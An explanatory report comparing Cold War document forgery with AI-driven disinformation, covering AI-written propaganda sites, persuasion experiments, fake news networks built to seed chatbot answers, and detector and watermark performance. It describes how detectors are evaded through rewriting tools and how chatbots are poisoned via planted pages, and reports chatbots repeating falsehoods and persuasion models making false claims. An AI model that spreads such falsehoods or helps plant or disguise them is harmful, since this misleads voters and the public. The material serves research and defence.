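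According to New Books Network's summary of Cormac's book *Fakers* (2026), a small Special Operations Section did the work under Hans Welser, an Austrian refugee whom the British had once interned as a suspect. A forgery could take months. Welser's staff collected letterheads and signatures, matched the paper, envelopes and even staples, and chose carefully where to post the result. In 1959 they ran 15 projects, seven of them against a communist-backed youth festival in Vienna.

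Most of the information in the forgeries was true, though selectively edited, but the named source was false. A leaflet from a supposed African liberation movement or religious organisation could stir up readers more than the same facts from the Foreign Office, and Cormac finds that some of this material incited violence or religious hatred. British officials justified much of the activity as exposing Soviet disinformation. When they noticed more Soviet disinformation in India in the mid-1960s, they remarked ruefully that it had "a rather I.R.D. character".

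The figures also suggest that an opponent can miss many forgeries, since the KGB probably produced many more than the Americans ever found. American officials detected only 12 Soviet forgeries in 1983, the highest of the annual totals they published for 1980 to 1983. The British programme averaged about 14 operations a year, and Cormac considers it small beside the Soviet one. The comparison is rough because British operations did not always involve a forged document and the two programmes peaked at different times.

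Former officials denied the accusations. H. H. Tucker, who had run the department's editorial section for many years, said in 1996 that claims of black propaganda were false. These denials held up for decades, so the British forgeries can have done little to discredit Western exposures during the Cold War. The damage came later, when the files showed that a democratic government had forged documents for more than twenty years while presenting itself as the side that corrected lies. That will make future British denials of forgery a little harder to believe.

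Cormac gives several reasons for the programme's decline. Welser's section could count its operations and the press coverage they received, but it struggled to show that they had changed anything. Senior officials wanted measurable results, especially during the deep budget cuts of the 1970s, and they increasingly preferred to leave such work to MI6, the foreign intelligence service. These pressures probably contributed to the closure of the whole department in 1977, but they do not fully explain it, because most of its staff did other work that ministers could have kept.

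By then the department had also worked inside the United Kingdom. Cormac's *The Information Research Department, Unattributable Propaganda, and Northern Ireland, 1971–1973* examines how this arm of the Foreign Office came to spread propaganda in Northern Ireland during the conflict. Kux's group never spread propaganda at home, though the freeze dispute had shown how easily material about a foreign enemy could be used there.

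### The case for caution

Kux's critics on the right thought he was too timid. One congressional staffer threatened to have his congressman complain to the FBI about the group's lack of aggression. Schoen and Lamb defend Kux's narrow scope. They argue that a broader mission would soon have made the group more enemies than it could handle. Disproving plain lies took little money and only favours that other agencies could spare.

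The group's caution also gave it some protection inside the State Department. In 1983 Kux persuaded Lawrence Eagleburger, the department's third-ranking official, to put his name to an article that made exposing Soviet disinformation official policy. Eagleburger warned in the same article against becoming "obsessed with the myth of a super Soviet Conspiracy". Sceptical diplomats could tolerate a group that worked on those terms, but they would have found it much easier to close one that attacked Israel, investigated American peace campaigners or forged documents of its own.

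This defence is plausible, but the State Department never had a bolder version of the group to test it against. It is also a better explanation of the group's survival than a justification for every time the group stayed silent. A forged transcript about American arms sales was just as false when an ally supplied it, and the public had as much reason to know about it.

The group's own restraint could not protect it from its friends' recklessness. It lost many of its White House defenders because of the Iran-Contra scandal, and it would soon need them against Shultz.

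## What does AI change about making and spreading forgeries?

Hans Welser's British forgers could spend months on one document. AI now does most of the work of writing, translating and illustrating a fake. It helps much less with getting the fake in front of people or into an outlet they trust. The main exception is chatbots, which have become outlets themselves and can repeat a false story.

### What has become cheaper

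A language model can draft in an afternoon as many items of disinformation as a large staff used to write in a week. At the height of its campaign around the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week, including blogs, memes, comments and posts by invented people. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that this took a team of 400, which works out to two or three items per person.

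AI can also disguise repetition. People are more likely to believe a claim they have met several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Campaigns have often exploited this by posting one message from many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines the use of a model to reword the message each time. Many people still post copies. In October 2026 a false rumour about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, spread with the help of 605 copied or nearly identical posts on X. IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026) adds that the analysis behind this count found no independent proof of coordination.

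The KGB needed two rounds of translation to get a Russian text into a Burmese newspaper. An AI model can do both at once, and it would probably avoid telltale phrases such as "competent bodies".

In 1983 the band Crass made its fake Reagan and Thatcher tape in a recording studio. A recent pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload made fakes with free AI tools, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. In 2025 Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, studied nine influence operations, some of which it linked to the Chinese and Russian governments. All nine had adopted AI for pictures, video, text and translation, but often used it badly, NBC News reported in *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025).

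Lower costs have also let in more competitors. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, told Axios for *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that many more companies can now offer influence operations as a service. As for volume, Wang's *Generative Propaganda Explained* cites reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau detected more than 500,000 AI-generated or manipulated posts linked to China in early 2025. That figure doesn't show how many people read the posts, and "manipulated" could include posts that someone edited without AI.

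Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite reports of the newest use of AI, in which covert operations hold two-way text conversations with members of the public. A KGB officer who planted a letter could not reply to every reader who doubted it.

Autonomous groups of AI personas are still closer to a forecast than an observed practice. *Beyond Spam Bots*, from the strategic communications research centre NATO StratCom COE, describes systems that would map people's psychological weaknesses, monitor their reactions and adjust tactics with very little human oversight. The centre tested eight language models to see whether this was technically feasible, but the tests did not show that anybody was running such a system.

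### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

The best evidence from a real campaign comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, using fictional journalists and a commercial design template. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) had collected nearly everything on the site for *Generative propaganda* before then, when the operators had no reason yet to hide their work.

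Until 20 September 2023 the site copied articles word for word from a few outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the source's name with its own. From that day its articles had new wording, but many still contained the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories that Fox News or Russian state media had published the same day. One article included a statement that it "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model". Others contained leftover notes showing that the operators had asked for a cynical tone about NATO and a slant towards Republicans. Some included a score for the importance of the original story, so the operators were probably using the model to help choose stories too.

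Because the switch was sudden, Wack and colleagues could compare the site's articles from before and after it, 22,889 in all, from April to November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed in the two months before the switch, so they used its busier months as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the effect.

To measure the range of subjects, they used a statistical model that sorts words into topics, 28 in the main analysis, and estimates each topic's share of an article. They then calculated the article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. An article about a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as the mixture becomes more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45 after the switch, and it rose for every number of topics they tried. This shows that a typical article mixed more topics, but not that the site as a whole covered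 more of them. The site also started drawing on more varied sources, which supports the claim that its coverage broadened.

The subjects also shifted between June and October, with crime, guns and international news becoming more prominent and American domestic news less so. The Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October explains part of the change, but coverage of crime and guns still increased after the researchers accounted for coverage of Israel and Ukraine.

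A survey of 880 American adults tested how persuasive the articles were, using ten about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The older articles were copied from practised partisan writers, so a 2023 language model had roughly matched professionals.

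The study can't prove that AI alone caused the increase in output, because the operators may have changed their staff or plans at the same time. It also reveals little about the forgeries. Most of the articles were there to make the site look like a working newspaper. The operation used the site to spread more than a dozen carefully made false stories, including one that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media posts repeated that story, and so did members of Congress.

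AI made it easy to produce the surrounding material that makes a forgery look real. The Czechoslovak service forged a single issue of an émigré newspaper in 1958, but DC Weekly's operators could fill a newspaper every day. After the site was exposed, they quickly set up several similar ones.

### How persuasive is AI?

Laboratory experiments suggest that a conversation with an AI moves opinions further than a text written by one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), the largest of these experiments, studied 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.9 points further than a 200-word message by the same model, a 41 per cent larger shift.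 A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average, though many people had worried that AI would tailor propaganda to each reader. Telling it to supply facts and evidence raised the effect more, from 8.3 points to 10.6. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with or ahead of a much larger commercial one. An operator could run a model like that privately, outside any AI company's safeguards.

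The experiments also tested whether false claims helped persuade people. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions produced false claims almost 30 per cent of the time. But telling a model to make up its evidence did not make it more persuasive. The number of claims seemed to matter more than whether they were true.

Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. Across 18,978 conversations in Hackenburg and Wagner's 2026 experiments, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters who had prepared for hours. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the models to human typing speed and message length, which cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants could barely tell a partner who made many inaccurate claims from one who made few.

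In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. In the second, a conversation with AI made participants 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Signing rose mainly among people who already sympathised with the cause.

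All these participants were taking paid surveys. A typical conversation in the 2026 debating experiments lasted 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long discussing immigration policy with a stranger. The experiments also tested arguments, not forged documents, and nobody was arguing the other side or publishing a correction. They show what AI can do once it has someone's attention, but not how often a covert operation could get that attention.

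### The chatbot as a new intermediary

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video, probably AI-generated, of a man who claimed to be a former student of Talarico's and falsely accused him of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Graphika and other researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that often invents whistleblowers. In the previous election cycle, the group spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota.

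The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested several AI products. When asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, did too, citing pages that did not mention the accusation. On the same day, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the real former student denied being the man in the video.

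The forged Carter memorandum of 1980 took weeks to spread. The Talarico video got into three AI products within about a day, without any editor at Google or Microsoft deciding to publish it. Both companies had announced election safeguards a month earlier.

Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's analysis and once directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that chatbots gave the accusation "the authority of an answer rather than a post". She also thinks they helped it reach a much broader audience than social media could. Her point about authority is plausible, but NewsGuard's test can't confirm the broader reach because it recorded the chatbots' answers, not how many people had asked. Brandt also says it isn't clear that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots.

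One set of fake local news sites was almost certainly built to influence chatbots' answers. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes research on these sites by VisionHeight, an Israeli threat intelligence firm. They covered at least 14 states, usually with five or six sites per state, and had names like "Wolverine State Report" and "Peach State Bulletin". The sites cited one another and repeated hundreds of times that one candidate was "the stronger choice" for voters who cared about housing, taxes or some other issue. This repetition is tedious for human readers, but it closely matches the questions that voters ask chatbots. Many news sites block the crawlers that collect web pages for AI companies, but these sites allowed them.

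VisionHeight confirmed that Perplexity, an AI search tool, cited one of the sites as its first source for an answer, but this is weak evidence of influence. The firm does not attribute the network to anyone, so the operator could be a foreign government or an American campaign consultant. The network had only 460 pages, about 33 for each state. Still, a few pages might be enough in a race for a local office or a judgeship, where hardly anyone else has compared the candidates.

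### Does seeding chatbots work?

The argument about deliberate seeding began with the Pravda network of about 150 websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that these sites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produce no original content. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to NewsGuard figures that Nukta reports.

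In March 2025 NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers to relevant questions. It concluded that the network was trying to spread these claims by influencing chatbots "rather than by targeting human readers" (quoted in Meduza, 2025). Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models.

A planted page can affect a chatbot's answer in two ways. An AI company may include it in the model's training text, or the chatbot may find it while searching the web. Web search is easier to exploit, because a single page may be enough if few others deal with the question.

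In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report finding little evidence of grooming in their own small audit. They concluded that chatbots cited the Pravda sites because of "data voids", or gaps in what the web offered. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no Pravda references for one of the questions they took from NewsGuard, about whether Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's network Truth Social. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) adds that the most worrying "groomed" behaviour may not last, because companies keep updating their models. An article in Lawfare argues that some errors come from data voids and others from deliberate seeding.

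Later tests support the data-void explanation. In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the error (Abu-Fadel 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The attack had happened two months earlier, so the chatbots could presumably find reliable reports about it.

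The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) paper *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested chatbots on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and each repeated the claim in about 70 per cent of them. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60 per cent and presented it as true in 28 per cent, while Mistral flagged or contradicted it in 20 per cent and presented it as true in 48 per cent. GDI also asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. The answers ranged from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence. Because GDI picked questions with few good sources, its percentages don't show how often chatbots mislead people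 in ordinary use.

GDI then tried giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites turned up for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample was too small to show that the list was useless. Other sites may also have already repeated the claims, as newspapers did in the KGB's "echo effect".

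The two sides of this dispute are closer than they look. A data void explains why a chatbot cites a bad page, but not who put the page there. Someone who invents an event also creates the void, because nobody else has written about it. For a while after each new forgery appears, the forger's version is therefore almost the only one available. This was still true of the Talarico video when NewsGuard tested the chatbots. Much less evidence supports the stronger claim that millions of planted articles have lastingly changed how models answer questions about well-known subjects.

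### What is still scarce

Getting people's attention is still expensive. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited Americans to talk to a persuasive chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each, while generating the chatbot's replies cost about five cents a conversation. They then advertised a $1 payment for taking part, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement wrote at least two messages.

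These prices allow a rough estimate of what an operation could do with $10,000. The calculation below rests on three assumptions:

- **Recruitment and text:** each conversation costs what Chen and colleagues paid.
- **Persuasion:** one person in 20 stays persuaded. This matches the effect that Chen and colleagues found about five weeks after a survey experiment, and people who arrive through an advertisement may be harder to convince.
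- **Human labour:** a human writer earns $5 an hour, spends 15 minutes on each conversation and persuades as well as the AI. The wage and the time are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Cost per conversation | Conversations for $10,000 | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes the replies | $4.88 | 2,050 | 102 |
| AI writes the replies | $3.68 | 2,720 | 136 |
| AI text becomes free | $3.63 | 2,750 | 138 |
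| AI writes the replies and recruitment costs half as much | $1.87 | 5,360 | 268 |

Replacing the human writer with AI persuades a third more people. Making the AI's text free then adds only two people, but halving the cost of finding an audience almost doubles the number persuaded. A smaller effect, such as the 1.9 points that remained after several months in the 2026 experiments, would lower the numbers in the last column without changing how the rows compare.

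Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign advertising. That comparison favours the chatbot, because they assumed it would work as well in real life as in a survey, while the advertising would keep only 1 per cent of its effect.

A covert operation can also get attention for free if a fake spreads by itself. Chen and colleagues quote prices from $2.70 to $50 for showing an online advertisement a thousand times. At those rates, the Talarico video's 850,000 views would have cost between about $2,300 and $42,500. Most fakes reach far fewer people, but AI helps indirectly by making them cheaper to produce, which lets an operator try far more often and gives them more chances that one will spread.

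Operators also still need outlets that people trust, because AI can copy a broadcaster's logo and a presenter's voice but can't put the result on the broadcaster's own channel. They mostly use existing outlets. Brandt's examples from Russia include an invented writer who placed articles on real news sites in 2016, freelance journalists who didn't know whom they were working for in 2020, and secret payments to popular American influencers in 2024. Other operators fake the outlet itself. One pro-Russian group has imitated ABC and Politico, and the title of NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* puts the rise in such Russian fakes at 850 per cent in a year.

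Inside knowledge is the hardest thing to generate. A language model can correct a misspelled name, but it could not have supplied the detail that Alexander Haig wrote "Dear Joe" and not "Dear Joseph" unless somebody had published his letters. A forger who wants private habits, current file numbers or a recent signature still has to steal them or trick someone into sending them. The makers of the Talarico video had found the name of a real former student, which made the story sound plausible for a day but also gave reporters someone to call.

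## Can fakes still be detected and attributed when there are thousands of them?

Investigators can still prove that a particular video or document is fake, sometimes on the day it appears. They can't check thousands of items one at a time, and automatic detectors make too many mistakes to do it for them. A better approach is to find the few campaigns behind most of the fakes and investigate those. Proving who runs a campaign is about as hard as it was in 1983.

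### Which Cold War tests survive

Clues in the language have lost most of their value. A language model is unlikely to write "competent bodies" or "Brazilia", and fluent English no longer suggests a native speaker. Formatting mistakes still help when the correct format is obscure, as the State Department's cable tags were, but a model can copy the format if genuine examples are online.

Comparing a fake with a record of the real event works as well as ever. In October 2026 a video on X seemed to show Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, collapsing face first. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Australian PM Collapsing, Falling Face First Into The Ground* (2026) compared it with an international news outlet's footage of his arrival in Fiji, in which he did not fall. The fact-checkers also used a detection tool, which rated the video 98.8 per cent likely to be AI-made. The footage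 is better evidence because anyone can watch it, whereas readers can't tell how often the tool gives real videos the same score.

This method needs a record to compare the fake with. If the fake shows a private conversation, the supposed speaker may only be able to deny that it happened.

Herbert Romerstein's trick of marking a letter before he handed it over would also still work. An office can give each recipient a slightly different copy of a sensitive document, then see which version a forger used. As in 1986, someone has to mark the material before the forgery exists. Some technology companies now try to do this automatically.

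### Watermarks and signed records

Google's SynthID watermark adds a signal to a picture or video while an AI system is generating it. People can't see the signal, but software can detect it. In October 2026 a video on X showed an officer freeing a bear cub from a concrete road barrier. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Verify tool found a SynthID watermark in the video. The watermark indicated that someone had made the video with OpenAI's products, but it didn't identify that person.

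C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, can also help to show that a file is genuine. A camera or editing program records where the file came from and how it has changed, calculates a short code from the file's contents, and signs the record and the code with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody later alters the file, the code no longer matches the contents.

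Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VendorBench-100* that watermarks and signed records both depend on voluntary adoption. They give no protection against generators whose makers don't take part, or against the huge amount of unmarked material already in circulation. A screenshot also doesn't keep the original's signed record. A picture without a watermark could therefore still be fake, and a real picture may have no signed record.

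A valid record shows who signed a file and what happened to it, but not whether the contents are true. A photograph of a forged letter, for example, can have a valid signature. The forger didn't know about Romerstein's mark, but today's forgers know about SynthID and can choose a generator without it.

### How well detectors work

Detectors look for traces of AI in material that carries no mark. For text, they have become very accurate under test conditions. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested them on more than 36,000 documents. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 per cent of the texts that AI had written entirely and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the researchers, caught the same share and flagged no human texts.

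The results were less clear for news articles published after the models' release. Several leading models flagged between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the articles that Pangram classified as human-written. Some of these may have been AI-written, but nobody could verify who wrote them.

Detectors are also easy to evade. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a model write research abstracts from the full articles, and Pangram missed fewer than 3 per cent of them. They then ran these and other AI-rewritten abstracts through Undetectable AI, a commercial program that rewrites text to fool detectors, and Pangram and a rival detector, GPTZero, each missed at least 96 per cent. Karr and colleagues used an older version of Pangram than Desai and colleagues did, so the current one may be harder to fool. They also didn't check whether the rewritten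 abstracts still made scientific sense, though that might not matter to a propagandist.

Image detectors vary much more. Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 of them on the same 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 fake and 21 real. The best, the commercial product Neural Defend, caught about 99 per cent of the fakes but flagged three real photographs as fake. Three other commercial products flagged no real photographs but caught only 25 to 35 per cent of the fakes. One free detector caught every fake but flagged 19 of the 21 real photographs. These false-alarm rates are rough because the test included so few real images. Accuracy scores can also mislead, because a program that called every image fake would have scored 79 per cent.

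The hardest fakes to detect were real photographs in which AI had changed one small area. The forger of the 1982 Northrop letter similarly changed only the addressee.

For audio, Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, compared their own detector with 1,768 people in an online listening game. The detector was right 94.5 per cent of the time and the people 68.7 per cent, but the detector scored only about 84 per cent on fakes from two families of newer voice systems. Free tools may do far worse. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) gives the best of ten open-source detectors a score of 70 per cent and the other nine between 48 and 63. The paper promotes a company's product, and that company had a reason to make free competitors look bad.

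Detectors often do worse on fakes from social media than on laboratory collections. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a test on deepfakes shared during 2024, in which no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy. Open-source detectors lost about half their AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5, so even a very good detector that loses half its AUC is close to guessing. In another test, lowering the quality of the files defeated most open-source detectors, which is a serious weakness for video because platforms usually compress it.

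### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a detector with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose a response unit scans 100,000 articles a week, of which 100 are AI-written forgeries and the rest are genuine and written by people. Let p be the share of articles that are forgeries (0.001), r the share of forgeries the detector catches (0.97) and f its false-positive rate. The share of flagged articles that are forgeries is then pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

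| False-positive rate | Forgeries flagged | Genuine articles flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.5% | 97 | 500 | 16% |
| 1% | 97 | 999 | 9% |
| 5% | 97 | 4,995 | 2% |

The first row uses the rate Desai and colleagues found for Gemini 4 Carbon on texts they knew humans had written. The rows for 0.5 and 5 per cent use the range they found for fresh news. The same detector could therefore be very useful or almost useless, depending on which rate applies to the material the unit receives.

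Small tests can't show whether a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough for large-scale use. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts. But a detector that wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of human texts would still make no mistakes on a sample that size about one time in 20. In the example, that rate would mean about 1,500 false alarms a week.

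The false-positive rate also depends on how people read the results. GPTZero can label a text "mixed" or report low confidence in its verdict. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting all these doubtful verdicts as AI raised the rate about tenfold.

### "Made by AI" does not mean "false"

The example assumed that people had written every genuine article, which is no longer realistic. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) states its main finding in its title. If AI had written 5 per cent of the genuine articles in the example, even a perfect detector of AI text would flag those 4,995 articles along with the 100 forgeries, so only about 2 per cent of the flagged articles would be forgeries.

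Karr and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before modern language models existed, but 15 per cent of those from 2023 to 2025, ranging from 2 per cent in chemistry to 27 per cent in theology. Some of the flags may be mistakes, but many researchers probably used AI to improve their English, which doesn't make their research false.

In September 2026 a video showed US Vice President JD Vance asking for "another chance" and saying that "things are bad". According to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of JD Vance Asking For 'Another Chance'* (2026), the video was AI-made, but Vance really had asked for "another chance" at a summit. A detector could establish only that the video was synthetic, so somebody still had to find out what Vance had said.

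The reverse mistake, trusting something because AI didn't make it, is at least as dangerous. Even a perfect AI detector wouldn't flag a real photograph with a false caption or a forged letter written by a person, and it would have flagged nothing the KGB produced.

### From single fakes to campaigns

The pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload emails journalists and fact-checkers fabricated videos, screenshots or pictures of graffiti and asks them to verify the material. The working group asked embassies to send in every fake they found, and Overload exploits the same thoroughness by supplying more fakes than anyone can examine.

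CheckFirst and Reset Tech exposed the campaign in June 2024. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024) reports that it had targeted more than 800 organisations. More than 20 of them shared the emails they had received, over 200 in total according to EU DisinfoLab. The operators seem to want to waste fact-checkers' time and to get them to publicise the fakes by debunking them.

The third report in the series, CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* of June 2025, counts over 700 emails and nearly 600 different fakes since September 2024. The fakes used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. The campaign has continued. Meyer's *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (2026) describes 141 videos about German state and local elections that appeared between 30 June and 28 August 2026. They falsely accused 53 politicians of murder, fraud, addiction and other things.

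In the United States, researchers found 16 videos that combined real footage of celebrities with altered sound and a CNN logo, according to *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026). "Matryoshka" is another name for Overload. Euronews' *Matryoshka disinformation campaign takes aim at Spain's election* (2026) reports that the campaign had moved on to Spain's election by late November.

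An analyst who examined each of these videos separately would have to do the same work hundreds of times. It is much quicker to look for signs that they share a source:

- **Accounts:** the same accounts post the videos, often as replies to news organisations and fact-checkers.
- **Infrastructure:** the same Telegram channels and websites distribute them.
- **Timing and reactions:** posts receive similar bursts of attention at similar times.

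Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes a clear example of the last sign. Some of the campaign's posts on X gained up to 200,000 views in an hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. Somebody had evidently inflated the view counts. The same pattern on many posts suggests a single operator, although several operators could have bought views from the same seller.

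NATO StratCom COE recommends this approach in general, advising defenders to look for coordination and patterns of behaviour before judging individual posts or their wording, because AI can vary the wording endlessly. But real supporters of a cause also share the same posts at the same time, so analysts need several independent signs, and even then any link is only probable. Meyer, for example, links the 141 videos to Overload with "high probability".

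Recognising the campaign seems to have weakened it in at least one region. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that the emails kept coming in Southeast Europe but had much less effect on fact-checkers, who knew about the campaign and had improved their digital security. The fact-checkers were judging the effect on themselves, but an email plausibly takes less time to deal with once its reader recognises the sender's methods.

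### Ten analysts and 300 fakes a week

In 1983 American officials detected about one Soviet forgery a month. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that a modern unit has ten analysts who each spend 30 hours a week on cases, and that a full investigation takes 20 hours. At the 1983 rate, investigations would take up 20 of the unit's roughly 1,300 hours a month, or less than 2 per cent.

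Now suppose 300 suspicious items arrive every week. Investigating them all would take 6,000 hours a week, the work of 200 analysts. The ten analysts would finish 15 items and fall another 285 behind each week.

The analysts could start with triage, a quick look at each item to decide which ones deserve more work. At 15 minutes each, the 300 items take 75 hours. If the analysts set aside 180 items that are harmless or have no audience, 120 remain. They then have time to investigate only 11, fewer than before, but they can choose the most important ones.

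Grouping items by campaign makes the bigger difference. Suppose each campaign produces 15 items a week and matching an item to its campaign takes half an hour. The analysts then spend 20 hours investigating each campaign instead of each item.

| Method | Hours needed each week | What the unit can finish in 300 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate all 300 items | 6,000 | 15 items |
| Triage, then investigate 120 items | 2,475 | 11 items |
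| Group 300 items into 20 campaigns | 550 | 7 campaigns, with 105 items |
| Triage, then group 120 items into 8 campaigns | 295 | 8 campaigns, with 120 items |

Only the last method keeps up, and whether it does depends heavily on the size of the campaigns. If the 120 items came from 24 campaigns of five items each, the unit would need 615 hours, about twice what it has. But fifteen items a week is realistic for a large operation, since the 141 German videos averaged about 16 a week.

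The calculation also leaves out a loss of certainty, because nobody fully investigates most of the grouped items. An item's origin in a campaign that regularly invents stories is good reason to distrust it, but doesn't prove it false. An operator could exploit this by mixing in a few true stories and waiting for the unit to denounce one.

Triage has a similar weakness if analysts judge importance by the number of views. An operator who buys 200,000 views can push a trivial fake to the front of the queue.

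### Letting AI do the sorting

AI could do much of the triage and matching, which take 135 hours in the last row of the table. If a model did this work and analysts checked one decision in ten, the checking would take about 14 hours and the analysts could investigate six more campaigns. The cost is also low. Desai and colleagues paid $27 per 1,000 documents to have OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol look for AI writing, compared with $376 for Pangram.

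Analysts would see false alarms and could correct them, but they might never see an important item that the model wrongly discarded. If the model discarded 5 per cent of the 120 important items, the unit would lose six a week. Checking one in ten discarded items would find none of the six in about half of all weeks.

AI models make different mistakes when they try to detect fakes. In Deshmukh and colleagues' image test, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged no real photographs but missed 65 per cent of the fakes. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 caught 90 per cent of the fakes but called all 21 real photographs fake. Both are general-purpose models, not specialised detectors, and newer models may do better.

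A model's explanation can also mislead the analyst who reads it. Claude Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date from before language models existed as proof that a human wrote the text. Desai and colleagues found that, for texts in which AI had put a person's ideas into words, the model's accuracy fell from 80 to 35 per cent when it used this argument.

Backdating a letter would probably not fool the model. When the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, at most four of the model's verdicts on the writing changed. Its verdicts probably rested on something other than the dates mentioned in its explanations. An analyst should therefore treat such an explanation as a list of things to check, not as an account of how the model reached its verdict.

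### Who made it?

AI models can now recognise authors by their style, as William Young of the working group learned to do with KGB forgers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for almost every text written by a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. For texts from eight other developers' models, it was right only 35 per cent of the time, and models often mistook texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude's. With a correct answer, investigators know which company to ask about its users, but not who those users were.

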